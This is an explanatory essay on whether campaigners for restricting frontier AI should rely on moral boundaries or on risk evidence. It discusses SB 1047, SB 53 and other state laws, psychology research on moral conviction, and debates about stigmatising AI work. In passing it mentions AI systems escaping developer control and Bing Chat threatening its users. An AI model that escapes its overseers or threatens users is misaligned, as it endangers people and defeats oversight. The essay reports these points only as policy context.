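# Moral boundaries or risk claims: how AI safety advocates should argue for restrictions

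## The choice between a moral and a risk-based argument

AI safety is a research field, and increasingly a political movement, concerned with the harm advanced AI could do, including human extinction. Many people in it want governments to restrict frontier AI, the most capable systems companies are building at a given time. Some want a pause, which would halt the development of more capable systems by law, treaty or agreement. Others want a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Advocates can argue for such restrictions by making a risk claim or by drawing a moral boundary. A risk claim rests on how likely and how bad a harm is, so new evidence can weaken it. A moral boundary is a restriction whose defenders say that crossing it is wrong, whatever the measured risks and benefits.

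### One law, two defences

Suppose a legislature makes it a crime to train any AI system that can do the work of a leading AI researcher without human help. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on similar bills in the United States and the United Kingdom, which seek to ban superintelligent AI. Two legislators vote for the law, which passes, but they give different reasons. One argues that, on present evidence, training such a system is too dangerous. The other argues that no one has the right to train it.

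Two years later, a respected research team publishes a paper estimating a 1% chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe. Experts had previously put the chance at 10%. (All numbers in this example are invented.) How do the two supporters respond?

The risk defender can dispute the study or redo the calculation. In its simplest form, the calculation compares the expected harm of allowing the system with the benefit society gives up by banning it. If p is the probability of catastrophe, H the size of the harm and B the lost benefit, the ban is worth keeping as long as p × H is greater than B, or p is greater than B/H. If the catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as the lost benefit is good, the break-even point is 2%, and a fall from 10% to 1% removes the case for the ban. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, the break-even point is 0.1%, and a 1% risk still clearly justifies the ban.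 A risk argument can therefore hold even after a large fall in the estimated probability, especially when the harm is extinction. But the defender needs to have stated the ratio, or at least the break-even point, before the study came out. Someone who called 10% intolerable during the debate, and calls 1% intolerable afterwards, will look as if they would have supported the ban at any probability.

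Whether the moral defender can dismiss the study as irrelevant depends on what they meant by "this." If the wrong is exposing everyone on Earth to a risk of death that they never agreed to, then the risk is part of the wrong, and at some low level the wrong goes away. Drivers also expose strangers to a small risk of death, and few people think that no one has the right to drive. This defender must also tell the legislature how much risk is acceptable. If the wrong is instead building something that could replace humanity, or letting a few companies decide the matter for everybody, then the study is irrelevant, but the defender must be willing to say that they would oppose the system even if it were perfectly safe. Many people who like the slogan would not agree with that.

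The blogger TFD made a related point in *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, about whether it is wrong to support AI companies at all. TFD observed that people who think it is wrong already believe these companies have a reasonable chance of causing something like human extinction. Hardly anyone would apply the rule to a firm that used AI to help puppies. TFD's conclusion that the rule can bind only those who share the belief is debatable, but the observation also applies to the imagined law. Much of what sounds like a moral boundary in arguments about AI depends partly on a risk estimate.

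### What a law forbids, why, and how strictly

People often confuse the content of a restriction with the reason for it and with how strictly officials apply it. An advocate who argues from probabilities rather than moral principle can still want a total ban.

The strictness of a restriction does not determine whether the argument for it is moral or risk-based. The British nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for a very strict restriction, a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but the argument on its campaign page is entirely about risk. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* argues that top experts put the extinction risk on a par with nuclear war and that a prohibition would prevent it. A mild restriction can likewise have a moral justification. For example, supporters of a law requiring chatbots to tell users that they are machines could argue that deceiving people is wrong. Such a law would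 cost companies very little, and its supporters would not need to measure any harm.

The reasons for a restriction can also change while the restriction stays roughly the same. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, give the example of abortion in the United States. The earliest legal restrictions there had to do with medical licensing and professional health care providers' desire to hold off competition from midwives and homeopaths, and the moral argument came later.

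Someone who makes a pure risk claim can have good reasons to want the imagined law to allow no exemptions, even for a government laboratory. In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses deontological bars, which are rules that people should keep even when breaking them seems likely to do more good. His main example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Far more people think they can foresee that a killing would turn out well than actually can, so everyone is better off if all of them refuse to act on their forecasts. The rule is absolute, but its justification rests entirely on consequences. A defender of the AI ban could similarly argue that if every laboratory is sure its own next system is the safe one, no laboratory's confidence should earn it an exemption.

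### Moral framing, moral conviction and indifference to consequences

Moral framing means presenting an issue in terms of right and wrong. The term describes the message, which may differ from the speaker's own reasons. For example, a campaigner who thinks about the issue in terms of probabilities can still use the slogan "no one has the right".

Moral conviction is a person's sense that an attitude is tied to their core beliefs about right and wrong. Luttrell and Togans (2021) illustrate it with two people who both dislike the idea of eating meat, one because they believe meat production is immoral and the other because they don't like the taste. Asking whether they are for or against eating meat would not reveal this difference.

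Psychologists measure moral conviction by asking people about it directly. Skitka and colleagues criticize researchers who decide in advance which issues count as moral. They mention a study of the 2004 US presidential election that classed abortion and gay marriage as moral issues, but not the Iraq war, without asking voters. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) used a common two-question measure in experiments on Americans' views of crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Participants rated, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), how much their position was "connected to your core moral beliefs and convictions" and how much it was "connected to your beliefs about fundamental right or wrong".

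Moral conviction is a matter of degree, and it can change. An attitude can become a moral conviction (moralization) or stop being one (de-moralization). Moral conviction is also different from strength of feeling, since an attitude can be important to someone, or very certain, without being moral. People with strong moral convictions tend to regard their position as a fact. In an analysis of 21 political issues that Skitka and colleagues describe, moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with the belief that one's own view is objectively true.

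In the first of Kodapanakkal and colleagues' experiments, one of the "moral" messages was about harm and used words like "misuse" and "damage". The "nonmoral" message was about the technology being expensive and inefficient. By that standard, a warning that AI could kill everyone is a moral message, although it is also a risk claim. An experiment that compares "moral" with "nonmoral" messages is therefore only a rough guide to the choice AI safety advocates face, since they rarely consider arguing that superintelligence would be expensive or inefficient.

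Consequence insensitivity comes closer to describing the difference between the two defenders of the imagined law. People are consequence-insensitive about something if they say they would oppose it just as much even if it proved safe and beneficial. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, measured this by asking Americans whether genetic engineering of plants and animals should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the 803 people whose answers were consistent enough to classify, 515 opposed the technology, and 366 of them (71%) agreed with the statement. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, used representative national samples and classed 81.3% of American opponents, 87.4% of German ones and 93.1% of French ones as consequence-insensitive. *The Moralization of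 Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar pattern among the minority of its participants who opposed using AI.

These figures are based on what people say, and some psychologists doubt that they mean it. *No Absolutism Here* (2016), a reply to Scott and colleagues, reanalyzes their data and reports that perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in the "absolutists'" moral judgments as disgust did. On that reading, people agree that they would oppose a harmless version, but they oppose the real one because they think it is harmful.

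Moral conviction also doesn't imply insensitivity to consequences. Someone might score 7 on both conviction questions because they think it is monstrous to risk other people's lives, but drop their opposition once they were convinced that lives were no longer at risk.

### How the argument reached the public

For most of its history, the AI safety movement had little need to choose between moral and risk-based arguments, because it mainly addressed experts and officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over roughly a decade to persuade elite institutions that the risk of extinction was real. People trained with this money went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls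 this the "inside game" and credits it with some real results, including the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and parts of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

Some people had wanted a different approach from early on. In 2023 the writer Erik Hoel advised AI safety advocates to copy climate activists, whose method he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". By 2025 a few advocates were on hunger strike, including Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. In 2026 the campaigning grew much broader. ControlAI and other groups paid popular video makers to cover the subject, and one such collaboration in 2025 had already drawn 1.6 million views. Unions and religious groups signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*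 (2026) alongside ControlAI and the protest group PauseAI. Online creators who claim a combined 300 million subscribers backed Team Human's petition for a global slowdown, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*.

The street protests are still small. On October 20, 2026, activists rallied across 50 US cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development, but the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office drew about two dozen people, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). About a thousand people marched in London a month later, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.

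Advocates addressing a general audience have to make a choice about framing that they don't face with a technical one. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research nonprofit Palisade Research, told a gathering of video makers that technical vocabulary means nothing to strangers in bars and airports, and that "I think we might all die" works much better. That is still a risk claim, but with a vague probability. One of the signs in San Francisco read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", which makes no claim about danger. The forum post *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* goes further and aims moral language at individuals. It urges advocates to denounce the people building artificial general intelligence as bad people, including those who do safety work at the companies.

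Insiders have pushed back. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Transformer quotes, expects a mass movement to fall into "reductive overtones" and to muddy the policy debate with unworkable proposals. Alexander found that each camp, those who work with the least irresponsible companies and those who want a pause or a ban, worried that the other was crossing a moral line of its own. (Alexander thinks that neither is, for now.)

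### Where the positions part

There are broadly three positions on how to argue for restrictions. Supporters of evidence-based policy, including a group of scholars who made the case in *Science* in 2025, want the strength of a rule to match the strength of the evidence. Others, including Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, treat the development of dangerous AI as a moral matter. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition that would end once a stated test was met. The disagreement between these positions depends on four questions, all at least partly empirical.

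A moral boundary might hold up better than a risk claim as AI products keep getting more useful, since a public that fears them one year may depend on them the next. This is true only provided that people who say they would support restrictions whatever the consequences still do so once they benefit from AI.

Passing laws usually requires compromise, but supporters who see a ban as a matter of right and wrong may reject a partial measure that would have reduced the danger. They may also help to turn AI into a party issue. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become one in the United States and that the movement must avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

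Advocates risk their credibility with either kind of argument. Officials and scientists may stop listening to those who sound like preachers or who predicted a disaster that didn't happen.

The last question is what happens to a restriction when risk estimates change, as they did in the imagined case. If an estimate falls from 10% to 1%, someone has to justify either relaxing the ban or keeping it. If the estimate rises, a rule whose strength depends on evidence may not be tightened quickly enough.

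## The case for resting restrictions on evidence of risk

Supporters of evidence-based policy want governments to help produce evidence as well as follow it. Few people openly oppose this. The dispute is about what officials should do in the meantime about a harm that could be enormous but that nobody has yet seen happen. In the United States, the dispute came to a head in California in 2024.

### The fight over SB 1047

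State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest AI models write plans for preventing catastrophes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit the plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or posed an imminent threat to the public. They would also have needed a way to turn their models off.

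Opponents complained that Wiener was legislating against harms nobody had observed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation, which she thought the bill largely ignored (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She added that the standardized tests developers would need in order to comply did not exist yet. A joint letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because no one had ever used such a model to cause a mass-casualty event.

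Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In a press release from California Senate District 11, Wiener complained that the governor was calling the risks urgent while telling everyone to move with caution.

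Five days before the veto, seventeen academics published a short manifesto for the evidence-based position, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They asked that the evidence behind any "highly committal" policy meet "a high evidentiary standard". In July 2025 all seventeen and three new co-authors published a fuller version in *Science*. Two of the new co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, were among the experts Newsom recruited after the veto to help work out a better approach, as Courthouse News reported. The third expert on that list, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had signed the original manifesto.

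### Marginal risk and the evidence dilemma

The *Science* paper recommends that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, the risk AI adds to what existing technologies such as search engines already make possible. Suppose that, of a hypothetical 1,000 amateurs who try to make a dangerous pathogen, two would succeed with a search engine and three with a chatbot. The chatbot accounts for only one of the three successes, so a rule about chatbots could prevent at most one. Better screening by the companies that sell biological materials might stop all three, which is why the paper also recommends strengthening society's protections outside AI.

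If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, comparing it with the last one will make every release look like a small step, even if the total danger grows enormously. California's later law, SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), avoids this problem. It excludes risks from information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, so a developer can cite a library book, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that the information was already available. For loss of control, where an AI system escapes the people in charge of it, there is no older technology to compare against, so all of the risk is marginal and the hard part is estimating it.

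Loss of control is also one of the risks with the weakest evidence. The *Science* paper relies on an international scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which found that AI already causes harm through scams, sexual imagery made without consent, bias and privacy violations. The report found only partial evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of control, and experts disagreed widely about all four. People who want a pause mostly worry about risks in this second group.

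*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting on limited evidence might produce ineffective or even harmful policies, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society vulnerable.

The *Science* paper proposes using policy to get the evidence sooner. Developers and outside testers would examine models before release and publish the conditions of the test, such as whether the developer paid the testers and how much time and access they had. Companies would have to tell the public, and not only governments, more about their safety practices. In 2024 an index scored 14 large AI companies on transparency, and most of them did badly on how they reduce risk. Agencies would collect reports of harm after release, as the US cybersecurity agency does for cyber incidents. The law would also protect outside researchers who attack a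 model in good faith to find its weaknesses. Many companies' terms of service forbid this, so researchers who try it risk a ban or a lawsuit.

### Why tie a rule to evidence at all?

One advantage of basing restrictions on evidence of risk is that people can find out when a restriction is mistaken. If regulators demand expensive safeguards because they believe a model helps amateurs make weapons, and careful trials show that it does not, anyone can point out that the reason for the safeguards has gone. Equally, a sceptical legislator who has agreed that trials should decide the matter has little excuse for ignoring them if they show that the model does help. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes this approach as adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state their uncertainties, and revise controls as they learn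 more.

Restrictions also do harm even when the danger turns out to be imaginary. Lofgren expected SB 1047 to stop developers from releasing open models, which are freely available and which many small companies build on, because the original developer would have been liable for what other people did with them. If the danger was slight, those companies would have lost their tools for little gain in safety. A ban on all frontier development would raise the same worry on a far larger scale, since it might delay medical and scientific advances as well as products.

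Resting restrictions on evidence of risk may also win them more votes. People who disagree about what is right can sometimes agree on what would change their minds, and an if-then protocol builds on that agreement by stating in advance what response will follow if certain evidence appears. The 2024 manifesto proposed a "blueprint" of such responses, and Transformer noted that it closely resembled the if-then commitments that the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky and others were already urging AI companies to adopt.

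Suppose two legislators disagree about whether, within three years, any model will be able to stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons (Karnofsky's example). One puts the chance at 5% and the other at 80%. They will not agree on a ban today. But they might both vote for a rule that if a model shows this ability in a specified test, its developer may not release it until determined attackers reliably fail to get the advice out of it. The optimist sees only a 5% chance that the rule will restrict anyone. The pessimist sees an 80% chance that it will apply, in the cases where the pessimist wanted protection. They can agree on what to do if the ability appears without settling whose forecast is better. Governments already use protocols like this in fiscal, climate and disaster policy, according to the *Science* paper.

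This approach works only if both legislators trust the test and its result arrives before the harm does. Early results are realistic for weapons advice, because testers can question a model before its public release. They are less realistic for a system that might escape its developer's control during training. Someone also has to enforce the response. Transformer, citing reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI, expected companies to ignore voluntary commitments under competitive pressure. It favored requiring companies to write commitments and keep them, but letting them choose the contents. SB 1047 would have done roughly that, so the bill was closer to the evidence-based position than its opponents suggested.

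### When the evidence is missing for a reason

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise the main objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that the available evidence is skewed and that a government that waits for more of it will keep missing the same kinds of harm.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing chatbot that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong, although other developers could have learned from it. Casper and colleagues add that many harms are hard to measure even when nobody is hiding anything. Developers can easily train a language model not to insult a demographic group and check that they succeeded. But the model may still associate the group with worse jobs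 or traits in subtler ways, which a simple test will miss.

Harms without precedent are the hardest case. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed during launch in 1986. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If every launch has the same independent chance of failure, nine clean launches rule out only failure rates above about 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, nine clean launches would still happen about one time in twenty. For larger numbers of trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. In the imagined law on AI researchers, a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as the lost benefit justified a ban at any risk above 0.1%. Showing from a track record alone that the risk is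 lower than that would take about 3,000 trials without a disaster. No one will get 3,000 trials of superintelligence, and each new model differs from the last, so the old trials count for less. Officials therefore cannot get direct evidence about such a risk, in either direction, in time to use it. They have to decide using judgment and indirect evidence, such as tests of what models can do.

Casper and colleagues also distrust the people producing the evidence. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organizations by number of papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. The universities are not independent either. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a survey of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Casper and colleagues found that five of the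 seventeen authors of the 2024 manifesto had business ties it did not list, including a vice president at Meta and a cofounder of Databricks. (The *Science* version does disclose its authors' ties.)

The historical part of the objection is the best known. Tobacco companies, and later fossil fuel companies, called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subjects blanked out and ask the reader to guess which one is about AI. One is from a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter about SB 1047 by Lofgren and other members of Congress. The quotations do sound alike, but people also ask for more evidence when there really isn't much, so the resemblance cannot show whether calls for more evidence about AI are a delaying tactic or a response to a real lack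 of evidence.

The tobacco companies' demand was dishonest because they were hiding evidence they already had. So the comparison depends on whether AI companies know more about the dangers than they publish. Hiscott concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because some heads of AI companies talk openly about the risks, though perhaps to look like the only people who can handle them.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) extracted the citations from 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This counts against the fear that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material, at least in public comments. It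 does not count against the worry that companies disclose evidence selectively, since a company that keeps its results to itself will also have less to cite.

### Ignorance as a reason to regulate

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. Casper and colleagues say limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but "the exact opposite applies" to process rules. If nobody knows how dangerous the models are, that is a reason to require companies to find out and document it.

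The paper lists 15 such rules. Developers would register their frontier systems, assess the risks, let an independent party assess them too, report serious incidents, and document their security and computing power. Governments would protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to study the risks. By the paper's count, the United States had only one fully in place in February 2025, a government AI safety institute.

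Most of the list is about documents, because companies otherwise have a reason not to produce any. Lawyers advise businesses against putting dangers in writing, since a company can lose a lawsuit years later over an engineer's worried email. If every developer must keep records that courts and the public can inspect, a company no longer protects itself by staying ignorant. Companies may object that the paperwork will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

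The 2025 *Science* article takes a similar position on most practical questions. It also recommends disclosure, outside testing, incident reports and protection for independent researchers, and it warns, with the same tobacco and fossil fuel examples, that people have used evidence-based policy as an excuse for inaction. It does not repeat the 2024 demand for a "high evidentiary standard." Casper and colleagues thank two of the manifesto's authors for discussions.

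The two papers differ more about size thresholds, which apply a rule only to models that took a certain amount of computing power or money to train. The *Science* paper calls these measures "fraught proxies" for risk and says governments shouldn't rely on them absolutely. Casper and colleagues accept the criticism for substantive rules, but for process rules they think the worst outcome is some paperwork for a few harmless companies.

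These arguments are not enough to justify a pause. A halt to frontier development is about as substantive as regulation can be, so by Casper and colleagues' own standard a lack of evidence can count against it. Someone who wants a pause on grounds of risk still has to argue that the possible harm is so large, or would come so suddenly, that waiting for the results of process rules is riskier than pausing. Defenders of a conditional prohibition try to make that argument. Together, though, the two papers do rebut one common reply to them, that the government should wait for the evidence before doing anything.

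### Laws that collect evidence

Three states have since passed laws of the kind both groups recommend. By 2025 the argument about evidence had changed somewhat since the fight over SB 1047. Newsom's working group, led by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, pointed to evidence that AI models contribute to chemical and biological risks. Wiener's office quoted that passage in a press release for the next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

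| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration of developers is open | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with some duties starting in 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly, from 2028 |

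SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, such as helping to kill more than 50 people in one incident, and what it will do if so. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally, which matters if the danger could arise before release. The law's opening findings refer to "building a robust and transparent evidence environment", which resembles the language of the *Science* article.

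Newsom criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, then signed SB 53, which also has a size threshold. Casper and colleagues' distinction makes these decisions easier to reconcile, because SB 53 mostly requires documents, and a badly placed threshold for documents does little damage. The law also requires a state agency to review recent evidence every year and recommend whether to change the threshold.

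The Illinois law addresses an obvious weakness in self-reporting by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act and explains each deviation, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from asking companies to describe their safety processes to asking them to show that the processes work as intended. But the auditor checks compliance with the act, not whether the models are safe, so a company that sets itself undemanding thresholds and keeps to them could pass.

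These laws offer some support for the claim that arguments from evidence can bring together people with different values. SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to anintent (2026), which cites NBC News. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". But agreement is easier when a law costs companies so little, and a near-unanimous vote for audits is no sign that the same legislators would vote for a pause if the audits went badly.

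The laws also leave it mostly to the companies to decide what happens once the "if" in an if-then protocol is met. SB 53 requires a developer to name its own danger thresholds and follow its own plan, but does not specify what California will do if an assessment shows that a model is dangerous. The state can send incident reports to legislators, who would then have to start writing a bill.

Congress may replace all of this. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and a bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators on a Senate draft want to override the state laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and let the federal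 government block models it considers unsafe.

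## The case for treating AI development as a moral line

Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, thinks working at an AI company is evil, whereas the new state laws treat frontier AI development as a legitimate business that needs closer supervision. Elmore spent a decade as an organizer in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. She has since told its members to be ashamed of their complicity in a technology that could end the world. She has also said she will stay out of debates about when powerful AI will arrive and how to test it, because they distract from getting outside control over the industry.

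Elmore and advocates who think like her make four claims. First, people act more readily on moral claims than on probabilities. Second, stigma discourages people from working on a technology or funding it, even before there is a law against it. Third, an industry that controls the evidence cannot bargain away a non-negotiable line. Fourth, treating reckless development as ordinary business misdescribes it. The fourth claim differs in kind from the others because someone could accept it even if moral language persuaded nobody.

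### Probabilities and the Carlsmith dispute

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he had left Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and would help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He added that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction or disempowerment, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He was joining anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help.

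Elmore publicly responded, "Sellout," and called the post "grade A cope." The journalist Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed her for Foom magazine in *The moral critic of the AI industry*, had read the post with some sympathy, but her reaction made him ask whether he had been too forgiving.

Rorvig's second thoughts are a small example of what advocates of moral language hope for. It is extraordinary for a new employee to say that an employer's product carries a double-digit chance of extinction, but readers could still weigh that risk against the good that Carlsmith might do, so the decision remained open. The word "sellout" left them nothing to weigh, and it gave no reasons. When Elmore shared the interview in *Read "The moral critic of the AI industry"*, a reader who thought that Carlsmith had probably made a bad decision asked whether she had explained her view anywhere.

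*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* provides more systematic evidence. A one standard deviation increase in how strongly people moralized AI predicted a 42% drop in how much they used it, even when using it would have benefited them. That is a big difference, but people can decline to use a chatbot on their own, without voting, donating or marching. The result also describes people who already held the conviction, so advocates can't infer from it how many others a moral message would win over, or for how long.

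### Stigma before law

In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2023) described how moral disapproval could slow AI without legislation. He noted that many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) focus on technical difficulty and assume that money and talent will keep growing. Miller argued that public anger could cut off both. He expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI, violent misuse and fear of extinction to provoke that anger.

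The backlash would rely on people's reluctance to be near anything they find evil. AI researchers would lose their status, and friends, landlords and spouses would shun them. Researchers on sex differences or intelligence have had decades to get used to being hated, Miller wrote, but AI researchers have little experience of it and could easily move to gaming or cybersecurity. Investors would sell their shares in corporations that owned AI laboratories until the corporations closed or sold the laboratories. Lawyers, banks and cloud computing providers would drop AI companies as clients.

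Stigma against AGI development would make laws restricting it easier to pass. Miller pointed to human cloning in the 1990s and to chemical weapons, which governments could ban fairly easily once the public had seen mustard gas in the First World War. Conversely, the stigma around cannabis in the United States faded from the 1960s, and many states then legalized it. Stigma would also help with enforcement, because people who think AGI development is evil would report relatives and colleagues who were doing it.

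In 2023, Miller took no position on whether a backlash would be good. He later called for one. The reply *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI* objected that he had described AI in such partisan terms that liberals might support it.

Readers of the 2023 essay raised the more basic objection that nobody was going to get very rich from human cloning soon, whereas companies expect enormous profits from AGI and governments may want it for national security. Miller replied that the benefits of AGI are speculative and that a public that found AI evil would not believe in them. This reply is more convincing about voters than about investors, who can look at a company's revenue. Miller also answered the worry about other countries by saying that the United States was the only significant actor, a claim that is much harder to defend now that Chinese laboratories are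 some months behind.

Another reader doubted that the anger would be directed at the most dangerous research, since a public furious about deepfakes (fabricated images or videos of real people) might demand only a law against deepfakes. AI companies have had no obvious shortage of recruits or money since Miller wrote, although his forecast extends to 2043.

Some supporters of a pause think it would fail unless AGI research were stigmatized. If the United States and China halted frontier development for ten years, other groups could spend the decade catching up on existing research and building data centers, so the pause might end with more competitors than it began with. One advocate replied in an online debate that a real pause would include a global taboo on AGI research, strong enough that as few people did it as now work on eugenics. The advocate said this pause would end only with a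 global consensus to accept the remaining risk, and that if the superpowers supported it, they could enforce it against countries that opted out.

A taboo would address only part of the catching-up problem, because companies would still build data centers for ordinary AI services, and the same chips could later train a forbidden system. The taboo might also come too late. Eugenics became taboo after governments had forcibly sterilized and murdered people in its name, but a pause is meant to prevent a catastrophe. And people who had learned to see AGI research as they see eugenics might never agree that it had become safe enough.

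### Evidence in the industry's hands

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he warned that a company could lose control of its systems, or go through an intelligence explosion in which AI rapidly improves itself, "without the public ever knowing." If a restriction starts only when certain evidence appears, the companies that hold the evidence partly control when it starts.

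Companies can also change their own promises. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that some of the company's earlier changes to its safety policy might well have been reasonable. He still took them as a sign of how little one can rely on voluntary policies, especially as competition raises the stakes.

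Advocates who draw a moral line would stop negotiating over the conditions for allowing superintelligence. If building it is wrong, a good test result is no reason to allow it, so a company gains nothing by making the result look better than it was. Advocates also don't have to win an argument with the company's engineers about what the test measured.

A moral line gives the industry less to bargain over, but enforcing it takes as much evidence as enforcing any other rule, because somebody still has to decide which systems cross it. Under the imagined law against training an AI that can do the work of a leading AI researcher, a company could no longer argue that crossing the line is safe, but it could claim that its new model falls just short. The company would have the model, the test results and the people who understand them. Regulators would need much of what Benton asks for to check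 the claim, including independent assessments, strict reporting of incidents and near misses, and disclosure of how quickly capabilities are improving.

### Recklessness as a description

Rorvig complains that corporations sell powerful AI as just another consumer technology and talk blandly about enabling it to improve itself. The heads of these corporations have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

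If an engineer believed that a bridge had a one in ten chance of collapsing, but opened it to traffic because a rival was about to open a worse one, most people would call that reckless, and a prosecutor might agree. Better paperwork would not change their minds. Miller suggested that governments could apply existing reckless endangerment laws to AGI research if enough people and institutions came to believe that it threatens citizens' lives without their consent.

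This argument seems right as far as it goes, and it doesn't depend on any theory about what moves the public. But like much of the moral language about AI, it depends partly on a risk estimate. The charge against AI companies is unusually strong because that estimate comes from some of their own leaders and staff.

Religious teaching can supply a moral argument that doesn't depend on risk. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Someone who argues from human dignity can object to certain uses of AI even if there is no chance of extinction. For the same reason, the argument does not lead directly to a pause. A person could accept it and want strict limits on how people use AI without objecting to more capable systems.

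### The technology, the company and the employee
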